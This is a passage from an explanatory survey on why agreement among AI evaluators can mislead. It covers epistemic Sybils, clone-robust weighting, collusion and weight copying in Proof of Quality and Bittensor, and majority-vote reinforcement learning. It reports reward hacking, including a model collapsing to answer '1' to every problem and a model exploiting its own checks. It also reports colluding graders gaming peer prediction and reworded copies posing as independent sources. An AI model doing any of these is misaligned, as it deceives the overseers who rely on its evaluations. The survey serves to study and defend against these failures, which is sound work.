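Evaluators may also agree because they all relied on the same evidence. If three agents read the same credit report and each concludes that a company will fail, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if one had read the accounts, another had read the bank records and the third had talked to suppliers. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) extends the idea of a Sybil attack to this case. An extra report is an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the truth beyond what the earlier reports contain, even if nobody intended to deceive.

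Bara proves that an operator who sees only the reports can't always tell the two situations apart. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, each report is right 70% of the time, and two reports both come back "yes". If the second is a copy of the first, the probability of "yes" is still 70%. If it is independent, the probability is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58, or about 84.5%.

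The operator sees two "yes" reports in both cases, so any rule must give the same probability in both, and that probability will be off by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them. Ignoring all repetition would avoid giving copies too much weight, but it would also discard real corroboration.

If the operator knows the evaluators' accuracy from checked outcomes, a long record can show which evaluators are permanent copies of each other. Two copies agree on every question, while two independent evaluators that are each 70% accurate agree on only 58% of yes-or-no questions. A record is less useful for agents that search for their own evidence, because two of them may share a source on one task but not on the next.

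Reports from one source are not always worthless after the first, because a second reader may catch something that the first misread. In Bara's model, the source differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each reader adds an error with variance ν². If the readers' errors are independent, the average of m reports has a variance of

σ² + ν²/m.

More readers shrink the second term but never the first. If the readers are copies of one language model, their misreadings are also correlated. With a correlation of γ between misreadings, the variance becomes

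σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m,

so part of the reading error is permanent too.

To test this, Bara had a small language model estimate the revenue of fictional companies from short memos. The figures in each memo were slightly off from the true revenue, and the model had to combine three of them to make an estimate. Bara then pooled the estimates as if they were independent and calculated an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The interval contained it for 94.0% of 300 companies when there was one estimate per company, but for only 26.3% when there were 32 estimates from the same memo.

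The extra reports made the interval much narrower but improved the estimate only a little. Averaging the reports reduced the error variance only from 9,177 to 7,510, as much as averaging 1.2 independent reports would have. Bara estimated γ at 0.72 from a separate set of companies, so the model mostly repeated its own misreadings.

In a second test, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, the interval contained the truth for 40.0% of companies. With 16 memos, when it was correct to treat the reports as independent, the interval contained the truth for 92.7%.

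Coverage stayed between 85.0% and 94.0% for 1 to 32 reports when the pooling method accounted for which reports shared a memo. Also accounting for repeated misreadings kept coverage between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara added this second correction after seeing the first fall short, so it should be tested again, although its settings came from separate data.

### Why removing similar reports can backfire

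An obvious defence is to group reports that look alike and count each group once. Bara tested this on four reports per company, which came either from one memo or from four. Templates then supplied an explanation for each estimate, in either similar or varied wording, without changing the estimates. The number of groups depended on the wording, not on how many memos the reports came from. Switching from similar to varied wording increased the average number of groups by 1.43, while switching from one memo to four increased it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

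With the similarity threshold that Bara had chosen on other data, the method wrongly merged 62% of pairs from different memos with similar wording and wrongly separated 85% of pairs from the same memo with varied wording. No other threshold brought both error rates below 85%.

The experiment is harder on the method than ordinary use. The templates never drew on the memos or the model's own explanations, so the text the method compared contained almost no clues to its origin. Real reports might repeat a source's unusual phrases or figures. The experiment does show that anyone who can easily reword a report can make one source look like several.

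Records of which agent read which source are a better basis for counting evidence, but they have gaps. Two documents with different names may depend on the same unrecorded source. Agents that gain influence by seeming independent have a reason to hide what they share. The hardest gap to close for an AI panel is that language models also bring knowledge and mistakes from their training, which no list of retrieved documents covers.

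### Sharing weight among similar evaluators

Another weakness of grouping is that a tiny change in one report can move it across the threshold and abruptly change the weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, studied how to avoid this when combining test scores. A benchmark with ten nearly identical tasks favours models that happen to be good at that task, so the ten should share some of their weight. They required weights to change smoothly and a new near-copy to take weight only from items close to it. Their constructions worked for items that can be placed as points in ordinary geometric space.

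Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extend the approach to any measure of distance, with floods of near-identical social media posts as their main example. Their simplest version works as follows:

1. Choose a radius, and link every two items that are no further apart than that.
2. Put two items in the same group if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other items.
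3. Give each group an equal share of the total weight, and divide it equally within the group.
4. Repeat this for every radius from zero to a chosen cut-off, and average the weights.

Suppose that in the earlier panel of three good evaluators and four clones, the cut-off is 1, the clones are 0.05 apart, and every other distance is greater than 1. There are seven groups at radii below 0.05 and four at radii between 0.05 and 1. Averaged over these radii, the clones' combined share is 27%, compared with 57% under equal votes. If their owner increases the number of clones to a thousand, their share rises only to 29%, whereas equal votes would give them 99.7%.

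Berriaud and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind, which depends on how spread out the near-copies are, not on their number. An attacker can escape the limit by making the entries less alike. The weights also don't reflect quality, so an operator would have to combine them with a measure of accuracy.

Equal sharing allows a different attack. If someone registers 99 near-copies of an honest evaluator, the honest one keeps only about a hundredth of the group's shared weight. The copies can match its verdicts until an important item comes up, then vote together for a bad verdict. These rules guarantee every evaluator some weight, but no particular amount.

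The result also depends on the measure of distance, which Berriaud and colleagues leave to the operator. A measure that compares the wording of reports has the weakness Bara found, in that a reworded copy counts again and independent reports that sound alike have to share weight. A measure that compares verdicts penalises accurate evaluators for agreeing on correct answers. Comparing errors on checked questions avoids both problems, but it again requires an answer key and misses colluders who behave independently until the vote they want to influence.

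Even with a good measure of distance, this method is better suited to clones than to the diffuse correlation in Kohli's panel. The two most similar evaluators there had an error correlation of 0.603, well short of duplication, and most of the others overlapped moderately. Because the panel has no tight cluster to down-weight, the method would probably give the nine votes nearly equal weight.

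## Networks that pay AI evaluators for agreeing: Proof of Quality and Bittensor

Splitting weight among near-identical evaluators requires someone who can inspect them and decide which are alike. Some networks have nobody who can do this. They pay strangers to run AI models on their own computers, and pay other strangers to grade the results. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so these networks pay an evaluator more the closer its score is to the consensus. Some also give more weight to evaluators whose scores are closer to it.

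Proof of Quality is a design for networks that pay AI evaluators for agreeing, and researchers have tested it in simulations. Bittensor is a live network, and its cryptocurrency was worth about $3.4 billion in March 2026.

### Five scorers and their consensus

A user of a decentralised network cannot see which model a stranger's computer ran. Cryptography could prove which one it was, but the proofs take too much computation for a model that has to reply within seconds. Proof of Quality instead scores each answer with small programs that need little computation.

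*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network with five of these scorers. Three were bi-encoders, which turn two texts into separate lists of numbers and compare the lists. The other two were cross-encoders, which read both texts together. Five open language models had each answered 200 questions about short passages and summarised 200 news articles, which gave 2,000 outputs to score.

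In each of 5,000 rounds, the simulation drew one output and three scorers at random. Each scorer rated the output from 0 to 10, and the network combined the ratings into a consensus. If s is an evaluator's rating and c is the consensus, its deviation is

d = |s − c| / 10.

An evaluator's pay rises with 1 − d and falls with the time it takes. In one version of the scheme, the consensus is a weighted average, and the network updates each evaluator's weight w after every rating:

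w ← w(1 + L(0.5 − d)),

where L is the learning rate. A fixed minimum and maximum keep the weight within bounds.

Tian and colleagues checked the scorers by measuring how many words each output shared with a reference answer, which is a reasonable test for short answers but a crude one for summaries. The scorers also rated each output by comparing it with the same reference answer, which they would not have on most real jobs.

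### A bad scorer that gained weight

Four of the scorers tended to rate better outputs higher, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.75. The fifth, a cross-encoder, tended to prefer worse answers, with a correlation of −0.487 overall and −0.635 on the questions alone. Its mean deviation from the consensus was only 0.213, so the update increases its weight, multiplying it by 1 + 0.287L.

The best scorer had a mean deviation of 0.090, so its weight grew faster, by a factor of 1 + 0.41L per rating. This advantage disappears once both scorers reach the maximum weight. With a learning rate L of 0.1 and a maximum of five times the starting weight, for example, the best scorer would reach the maximum after about 40 ratings and the worst after about 57. Each scorer made about 3,000 ratings in the simulation, so their weights would have been equal for nearly all of it.

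An evaluator loses weight only when its rating is more than five points from the consensus. An evaluator that always gave a 5 could never be that far away, so its weight could rise to the maximum even if it read nothing.

Pay was not a much better way to identify the bad scorer. It earned 0.496 per job while the others earned about 0.9, but most of that gap was a penalty for being slow. If it had made the same errors but been as fast as the others, it would have earned nearly 0.8. Pay also depended on panel size. A lone scorer always agrees with itself, and average pay fell from 0.935 on panels of one to 0.808 on panels of five, although the scorers were the same.

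Combining the ratings with a median or a trimmed mean dealt with the bad scorer better. When all five scorers rated every output, the mean of their ratings had a correlation of 0.581 with quality, while the median had 0.748, almost as high as the best single scorer's 0.754. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest, reached 0.725. Neither method needs a track record; they ignore extreme ratings, which helps as long as those ratings are usually wrong.

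### Four dishonest scorers out of five

Tian and colleagues then made four of the five evaluators (80%) malicious and measured how much the attack changed the average pay of the computers that produced the outputs. The quality of the outputs did not change, so a perfect defence would have kept average pay the same.

| Attack | Plain mean | Trust-weighted mean | Median or trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
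| Add random noise to each rating | −1.1% | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Make large changes now and then | −2.2% | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| Lower every rating | −52.1% | −52.2% | −57.2% |
| Raise every rating | +39.3% | +39.4% | +44.9% |

The trust weights made almost no difference to any attack. The median and the trimmed mean reduced the effect of noise and occasional changes, but made the two coordinated attacks worse. They give identical results here because dropping the highest and lowest of three ratings leaves only the middle one. With four attackers among five scorers, every panel of three has at least two attackers. If the honest scorer is on the panel, the plain mean still includes its rating, while the median usually discards it.

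Tian and colleagues give two reasons why the weights failed. The first is feedback. The network measures each scorer's deviation from a consensus that the attackers helped to set. Suppose an output deserves a 7. An honest scorer gives it a 7, while two attackers each subtract four points and give it a 3, so the mean is 4.33. Each attacker's deviation is 0.13 and the honest scorer's is 0.27, so the attackers earn more and gain weight faster. The same kind of trust loop favoured the four clones in the seven-evaluator example.

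The second reason is that the weights saturate. All three deviations in this example are below 0.5, so even the honest scorer gains weight, and over many rounds every evaluator reaches the maximum. Tian and colleagues suggest recalibrating the update so that ordinary deviations don't raise weights, and adding other evidence of reliability, such as occasional tasks with better supervision. Recalibration alone would deal with saturation but not feedback, because an update that separated the evaluators in this example more sharply would favour the attackers.

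The simulations also leave out some of the attacks an open network would face. The proportion of malicious evaluators was fixed, so no attacker could keep adding identities. With only five scorers in the pool, one or two extra identities would have changed the results considerably. In *PoQ-Judge*, a follow-up from June 2026, evaluators are still paid for closeness to the consensus, and weights still depend on deviation from it.

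### Bittensor: votes in proportion to stake

Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, each for one kind of AI work, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. Participants called miners do the work, and others called validators score it. Miners get 41% of the new tokens that each subnet receives, validators get 41%, and the subnet's owner gets 18%.

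A validator's weight comes from its stake, the value of the tokens that it and its backers have locked up. According to a 2025 version of Bittensor's guide for validators, the network counted a subnet's own tokens in full and TAO, its main currency, at 18% of the amount staked. Only the 64 validators with the most stake in a subnet could submit scores.

Financial incentives make trust self-reinforcing here. Stake is not a track record, but a validator's record of agreeing with the consensus helps to attract it. Backers receive part of a validator's earnings, so they have a reason to choose validators with high returns, which depend partly on agreement.

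As of November 2026, the rules in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* work as follows:

1. Each validator divides one unit of score among the miners.
2. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support. This stake-weighted median is the consensus.
3. The network cuts every higher score down to the consensus, which Bittensor calls clipping.
4. It multiplies each clipped score by the validator's stake and adds up the results. Miners are paid in proportion to these totals.
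5. It splits the validators' pay among the miners in the same proportions, and each validator collects a part equal to its share of each miner's total. These shares change gradually, typically by combining 10% of the latest figure with 90% of the old one.

Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. The second and third validators together hold 60% of the stake and both gave at least 0.20, so the consensus score is 0.20. The network clips the third validator's score from 0.50 to 0.20, and the miner's stake-weighted total is 0.16.

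The first validator supplied a quarter of that total with 40% of the stake, so it earns less per token than the other two. The third earns as much per token from this miner as the second, but it has wasted 0.30 of the score it could have given to other miners. The first and third would both have done better to give the consensus score. The third loses just as much if it had correctly spotted an excellent miner before the others did.

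A subnet's owner can soften the penalty for high scores, but the full penalty is the default. Subnets that use a newer version of the rules calculate the shares in step 5 differently.

### How a minority of the stake can grow

Clipping is meant to stop a coalition of validators from overpaying its own miners. Bittensor acknowledges that this protection depends on honest validators holding most of the stake. Its simulations show that even an honest majority is not always enough, because rewards add to stake, and a coalition that earns more than its share of rewards will hold a growing share of the stake.

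In these simulations, honest participants started with 60% of the stake. If honest validators all gave the same scores, the honest side had to do at least 60% of the useful work to keep its share. That minimum rose to 67% if their scores typically varied by 20% around the average, and to 73% if they varied by 40%. Bittensor reports that scores on real subnets usually vary by 20% to 40%. At the upper end of that range, a coalition that starts with 40% of the stake and does 30% of the useful work can eventually gain a majority.

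Disagreement among honest validators helps the coalition because the consensus score is a stake-weighted median. When the coalition gives one of its own miners a high score, it supplies 40% of the stake and needs only another 10%, which is a sixth of the honest stake. The consensus is therefore the highest score that a sixth of the honest stake supports. If honest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40% of their average, this is about 39% above that average. The coalition can also score honest miners at zero, which lowers their consensus scores to about 39% below the honest average.

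Without the penalty on validators' rewards, the honest side needs 78% of the useful work instead of 73%, so the penalty helps only modestly. Lowering the share of stake needed for a consensus would let smaller coalitions manipulate it. Raising the required share above half would also be risky, because an honest side with 55% of the stake could no longer reach a consensus alone.

### Who holds the stake

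Whether honest validators hold most of the stake depends on very few people. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. Many wallets belong to miners, who have less use for stake, but even among validators the richest 1% held 66%. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake.

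These figures show that a small group could have taken control, but they are not evidence that one did. They may understate the danger, since one person can own several wallets. The figures also predate a major reform in February 2025, which gave each subnet its own token and ended the 64 largest validators' role in dividing rewards among subnets. *SoK* (2024), a survey published before the reform, described it as promising but untested. Lui and Sun expected the reform to change how concentrated the network was, but left its effects to later research. They work at FLock.io, which is also a decentralised AI project.

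Lui and Sun also found that validators' rewards had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with their stake, but only about 0.50 with their performance. The first correlation is unsurprising, because the network pays validators in proportion to stake. The second is little evidence of the quality of their work, because "performance" here means agreement with the consensus, and no one checked whether the scores were right.

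Their main proposal is to ignore any stake a wallet holds above the 88th percentile. On the historical data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting its tokens among several wallets (a Sybil attack), and past data can't show how well the cap would withstand that.

They also suggest paying validators more for agreement, partly to discourage them from copying one another's scores. This would probably encourage copying instead, because the best way to agree with the consensus is to copy it.

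### Copying the consensus

Evaluating miners costs money, and Bittensor publishes validators' scores so that anyone can check the payments. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), by Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, reported that some validators had stopped evaluating and were submitting other validators' scores. The copiers earned as much as honest validators, and sometimes more.

According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a guide updated in August 2026, the most effective copiers waited for the scores to appear and then submitted the stake-weighted median for each miner, rather than copying any single validator. Honest validators occasionally disagree with the others and lose money each time, so many large copiers had higher returns per token than any honest validator.

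Opentensor showed why with a short proof. If a validator's own scores don't affect how much miners earn, raising its score for a miner increases the validator's reward until the score reaches the consensus, and any excess earns nothing. A validator therefore earns the most in any one round by submitting the consensus scores.

New validators have a further reason to copy. Taostats explains in *Weight Copying* that miners on some subnets ignore requests from validators with little stake. A new validator needs stake before it can evaluate the miners properly, but it needs good returns to attract that stake. It can get those returns by copying other validators' weights instead of evaluating the miners itself.

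Besides letting some validators avoid work, copying can keep the consensus from changing. If copiers with more than half of a subnet's stake all repeat the last consensus, step 2 produces it again, whatever the other validators report. A new miner that starts with a score of zero then stays at zero, however good its work is. Even with fewer copiers, the consensus appears to have broader support than it does, because only a few validators still evaluate the miners' work.

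### Hiding scores until they are out of date

Bittensor's main response to copying is commit-reveal. Validators submit their scores in encrypted form, and the network publishes and uses them only after a delay. A copier can see only old scores, so its scores differ from the consensus if the miners' performance has changed since.

Opentensor tested the idea on records from 30 subnets in May 2024. It added an artificial validator with 5% of the stake that always repeated the latest public consensus, and tried delays of up to about a day. On 20 subnets, a delay of between 72 minutes and nearly 23 hours was enough to bring the copier's return per token below that of the median validator. None of the delays tested was enough on the other ten.

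In a shorter account of the same work in *Poster*, Liu, Yu and Steeves (2024) report that longer delays reduced the copier's relative return by 0% to 11%, depending on the subnet.

Reductions of this size may not persuade a copier to stop. Its main alternative to evaluating is to stake its tokens with another validator, which by default takes an 18% commission on the earnings. Copying is more profitable than that unless it earns less than 82% of the median validator's return, which did not happen on any of the 30 subnets. The comparison also leaves out the money a copier saves by not evaluating anyone.

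In the early version, validators had to reveal their own scores, so they could wait to see everyone else's and then decide whether revealing would benefit them. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, another guide updated in August 2026, describes the current solution, in which scores unlock automatically at a set time. However, Bittensor's settings page *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* still lists a manual method alongside the automatic one, so a validator using the manual method may still be able to withhold its scores.

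The official settings page lists commit-reveal as on by default for new subnets, but the official August guide lists the default as off. Either way, each subnet's owner decides whether to use it. When it is on, the network rejects scores that validators submit openly.

The standard delay is one scoring round, or about 72 minutes, and subnet owners can raise it to as many as 100 rounds through Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period* setting. In Opentensor's 2024 simulation, a delay of one round was enough on only five of the 30 subnets. A longer delay makes payments respond more slowly to changes in the miners' work. A subnet may also remove a new miner before the miner's first scores count, unless the owner also extends the period in which newcomers are safe from removal.

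The greatest weakness of commit-reveal is that old scores may still be accurate when they are revealed. Bittensor concedes in its guide to weight copying that the method fails if the ranking of miners hardly changes, and advises owners to design subnets in which miners have to keep improving. That is easier in a competition to build better models than when the work is routine and this week's best miner is likely to be next week's too.

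Bittensor's second countermeasure, liquid alpha, changes how quickly validators build up the shares in step 5. Shares in miners with low consensus scores grow faster than those in highly rated ones, so a validator that recognises a promising miner early gains more than one that follows later. In Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), liquid alpha shortened the delay needed on eight subnets, in two cases from 15 rounds to seven. In a small simulation, it cut a copier's reward by about a quarter soon after one miner's score jumped sharply. When the score changed only a little, the cut was 6%, and from the eighth round on, liquid alpha helped the copier.

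Copying may have become less profitable since these tests. In *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, TAO Daily quotes a staking service that calls the difference in returns between copiers and other validators "now negligible". This is weak evidence, because the service was promoting its own policy of avoiding copiers. Even with equal returns, copiers would profit more because their costs are lower.

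### Tests with known answers

Commit-reveal does not prevent collusion, because validators can privately agree on their scores before submitting them. To deter collusion, Opentensor suggested adding occasional test jobs with known answers. If a proportion p of the jobs are tests, the penalty for failing one has to be about 1/p times what a validator gains by cheating on an ordinary job. With one test in every 50 jobs, the penalty would be about 50 times that gain, and the network could collect it only from validators with that much to lose. Opentensor left the details to future work.

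The better-supervised tasks that Tian and colleagues recommend would serve the same purpose. As with any checked outcomes, evaluators must not be able to recognise the tests. For subnets that generate images or summarise text, where there is often no agreed answer, Opentensor proposed peer prediction, which pays an evaluator according to how well its report predicts another evaluator's.

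## Training models on agreement: majority-vote rewards and peer prediction

Networks that pay for closeness to the consensus influence evaluators only through their owners, who decide how to respond to the payments. Reinforcement learning changes the model directly, making outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. When the reward is agreement, training often improves the model at first. Training for too long can produce a model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question but gets almost every question wrong.

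### Treating the most common answer as correct

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the very questions it has to answer, without an answer key. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Sample 64 answers from the model.
2. Treat the most common final answer as correct.
3. Take 32 of the samples, and give a reward of 1 to each one that matches this answer and 0 to the rest.
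4. Update the model so that the rewarded answers become more likely, and use the updated model for the next vote.

The samples act as a panel of voters that all come from one model, so training the model on their majority answer changes every voter. This creates a trust loop, because an answer that wins one vote becomes more likely to win the next.

The early results were still impressive. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the MATH-500 test. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On all the benchmarks, single answers from the trained model were right more often than the original model's majority vote, so training had done more than teach the model to repeat its original consensus.

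Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to lucky hits, where a sample gets the correct reward even though the majority answer is wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose a model gives ten wrong samples, and the most common answer appears twice. The other eight samples get a reward of 0, which is correct because they are wrong, so 80% of the rewards are correct. But training in this example reinforces only the two wrong samples that match the most common answer, so the 92% is less reassuring than it sounds.

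A better explanation is that mistakes on different problems can cancel out. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that when a model trains on a large batch of problems, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest comes from the other problems in the batch. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

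To test this, they compared the direction in which faulty rewards push a model with the direction in which correct rewards push it. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and a negative score means the faulty rewards push the model away from the correct direction. Reversing a random 20% of the correct rewards left the score at about 1. Reversing 20% by a fixed rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, cut it to 0.29, and reversing 31% by the same rule cut it to −0.13. The mistakes of majority voting behaved like random ones. Correlated errors weaken a panel in a similar way, but in training the errors have to be shared across problems instead of evaluators.

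Training with correct labels still works better. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of the model's majority vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with rewards based on correct labels. Wilson and colleagues did not analyse longer runs, in which other researchers found a more serious problem.

### From better answers to the same answer every time

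*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems, using 32 samples per problem. When the model trained on either 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems, majority-vote rewards improved its accuracy on separate tests about as much as rewards based on the correct answers did.

The third collection, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked somewhere between 400 and 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on correct answers eventually achieved, then fell sharply while the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered "1" to every problem, along with strings of unrelated words. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and the 7B model collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

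The reward encouraged the model's collapse. Samples that all have the answer "1" always match the majority, so they earn the maximum reward on every problem. Solving every problem correctly would earn no more and is much harder to learn.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried majority voting and four rewards based on the model's own confidence. All five produced the same rise and fall. The researchers, who include several of TTRL's inventors, then combined the settings that had delayed the collapse most, but training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

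They also worked out what majority voting does to a single problem. If the majority answer has probability p, one round of training can raise it to at most

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by up to e^(1/β). If the odds double each time, an answer that starts at 40% reaches 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91%. Whether the answer is correct makes no difference.

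An experiment by He and colleagues with one of the confidence rewards showed the same tendency. They trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training just increased the model's confidence in its original preference.

### Why collapse takes many problems

A model's growing certainty about each separate problem doesn't explain why it would give the same answer to all of them. He and colleagues found a clue when they varied the number of training problems but always trained for 600 steps. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the model learned to earn rewards without solving the problems. Wrong labels alone were not enough to cause a collapse, since the model still improved on other tests when trained on 32 problems chosen because the initial majority was almost always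 wrong.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on parameters shared across problems. Some of a model's parameters mainly affect its answers to one problem, while others affect its answers to all of them, for example by making it favor a particular number. With N problems, each gets only 1/N of the training, but training on any of them changes the shared parameters. While the model is undecided on many problems, a slight shared preference for one answer can win extra votes, which strengthen the preference. Once the model is confident about a problem, the shared preference has little effect on it. With more problems, the model takes longer to become confident about each one, so the shared preference has more time to grow.

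Ding's simplest version has two possible answers and three samples per problem. Let p be the initial probability of each problem's preferred answer, with half the problems preferring one answer and half the other. If λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, Ding's theory and simulations put the critical number of problems at roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² ln(0.0962 / F)), where F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

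With λ = 0.1, collapse takes about 370 problems if p is 60% and about 1,900 if p is 70%. If p is above 79%, a small shared preference shrinks no matter how many problems there are. Halving λ quadruples the number of problems needed for collapse.

A real network is less predictable because training also changes how the problems influence one another. Even so, when Ding trained a small language model on majority votes, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. Over nine training steps, errors in Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have, which may be an early sign of the same process.

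### How researchers have delayed or prevented collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before performance collapses. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, along with their correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. This gave close to the best results on other tests too. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also avoided collapse for three passes through the data.

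Another of their remedies breaks the trust loop by taking all the labels from the original model, so that training can't change the consensus. In their tests, this was more stable than updating the labels and about as effective. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels moved their model much less in the right direction, even though they were nearly as accurate as updated ones. Both findings could hold if training on fixed labels improves a model more slowly but remains safe for longer.

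*Don't Peek at the Answer* (August 2026) targets the shortcut directly by excluding the text of the final answer from the training update, so that the update acts only on the reasoning that leads to it. This kept training stable for ten passes, while ordinary majority voting ended with near-zero accuracy. Restoring the answer text to the update brought the collapse back immediately.

Results from short training runs may not hold in longer ones. *Co-rewarding* (2025) checks a model's answers against its answers to a rephrased version of the question, and reports stable accuracy where plain majority voting declined sharply. But in the ten-pass test in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, the model trained with this method became increasingly uncertain.

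Rewarding variety does not fully solve the problem either. Ding added a bonus for spreading answers more evenly across the problems, which stopped the drift towards a single answer, but the instability moved to another shared pattern and accuracy still suffered. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested a bonus for exploration, varying it between 0.3 and 1.0. A collapsed model recovered only when the bonus was 0.16 to 0.21 higher than the level at which a healthy model had collapsed. An operator who waits for clear signs of collapse therefore needs a larger bonus than one who acts early.

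None of these training changes provides information about which answers are right. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and marks some unlikely answers as wrong. This should filter out weak majorities, but a popular mistake can still be rewarded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows such a mistake gaining votes from round to round, and uses external tools to correct it.

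Obtaining correct answers for some problems also helps. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), correct labels for well-chosen problems substantially eased the collapse. However, the most successful way of choosing the problems required knowing which majority answers were wrong, and an operator without an answer key doesn't have that information.

He and colleagues favour tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than finding it. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, and had each model check its own solutions. The model briefly exploited errors in its checks around step 200, but the checks then became more accurate again and the model kept improving. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%. Answers to questions about kindness or good judgement are rarely so easy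 to check.

### Rewarding only informative agreement

Peer prediction changes what counts as agreement. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way to pay people for honest reports that nobody can verify. Their version required the operator to know in advance how different people's reports were related. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) credits Dasgupta and Ghosh with the first version that avoids this by comparing reports on many items. For yes-or-no verdicts, their 2013 rule amounts to

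score = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items.

The second term measures how often two graders would agree just because of their general habits. An operator can estimate it by comparing one grader's verdict on a randomly chosen item with the other grader's verdict on a different item.

Suppose half the items deserve a "yes". Two graders who each approve 90% of items at random agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Their grades on different items also match 82% of the time, so they score 0.82 − 0.82 = 0. Two honest graders who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. Each approves half of all items, so their grades on different items match only 50% of the time, and they score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

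If the other grader is honest and 80% accurate, a grader with accuracy q scores 0.6 × (q − 0.5). Improving from 80% to 90% raises the score from 0.18 to 0.24. Guessing scores 0, and an 80% accurate grader that reverses every verdict scores −0.18. Honesty is therefore the best response to an honest partner. But if both graders are 80% accurate and reverse every verdict, each scores 0.18, the same as if both were honest.

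| Two graders | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 90% at random | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Approve everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 80% accurate, error correlation of 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 80% accurate clones | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Colluders following a shared random key | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

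The colluders in the last row might agree to approve every item whose serial number is odd. Without reading the items, they score as well as two honest graders who are never wrong. Subtracting agreement across items removes the reward for habits such as approving everything, but it can't distinguish knowledge from coordination that varies from item to item.

Clones get the same score without coordinating. The error correlation of 0.39 in the fourth row is the average Kohli measured among nine language models on one set of questions. At that correlation, two graders who are each right 80% of the time score 0.30. Two independent graders who are each right 90% of the time score 0.32, so shared mistakes raise the score almost as much as improving accuracy from 80% to 90% would.

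In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues (2016) extended the approach to verdicts with more than two options and proved that no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honest reporting. Such guarantees assume that the items are interchangeable, so they don't cover evaluators who use serial numbers to coordinate their verdicts. The extended rule also requires the operator to know, for each pair of possible verdicts, whether they tend to occur together, as *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains. Another version estimates this from a large number of reports, with a slightly weaker guarantee.

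In majority-vote training, the subtraction would remove the reward for answering "1" to every problem, because a model that does this also agrees with itself across different problems. It would not stop a model from becoming certain of a different wrong answer to each problem.

### A small model that scores much larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to long written answers. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert has read earns

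log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

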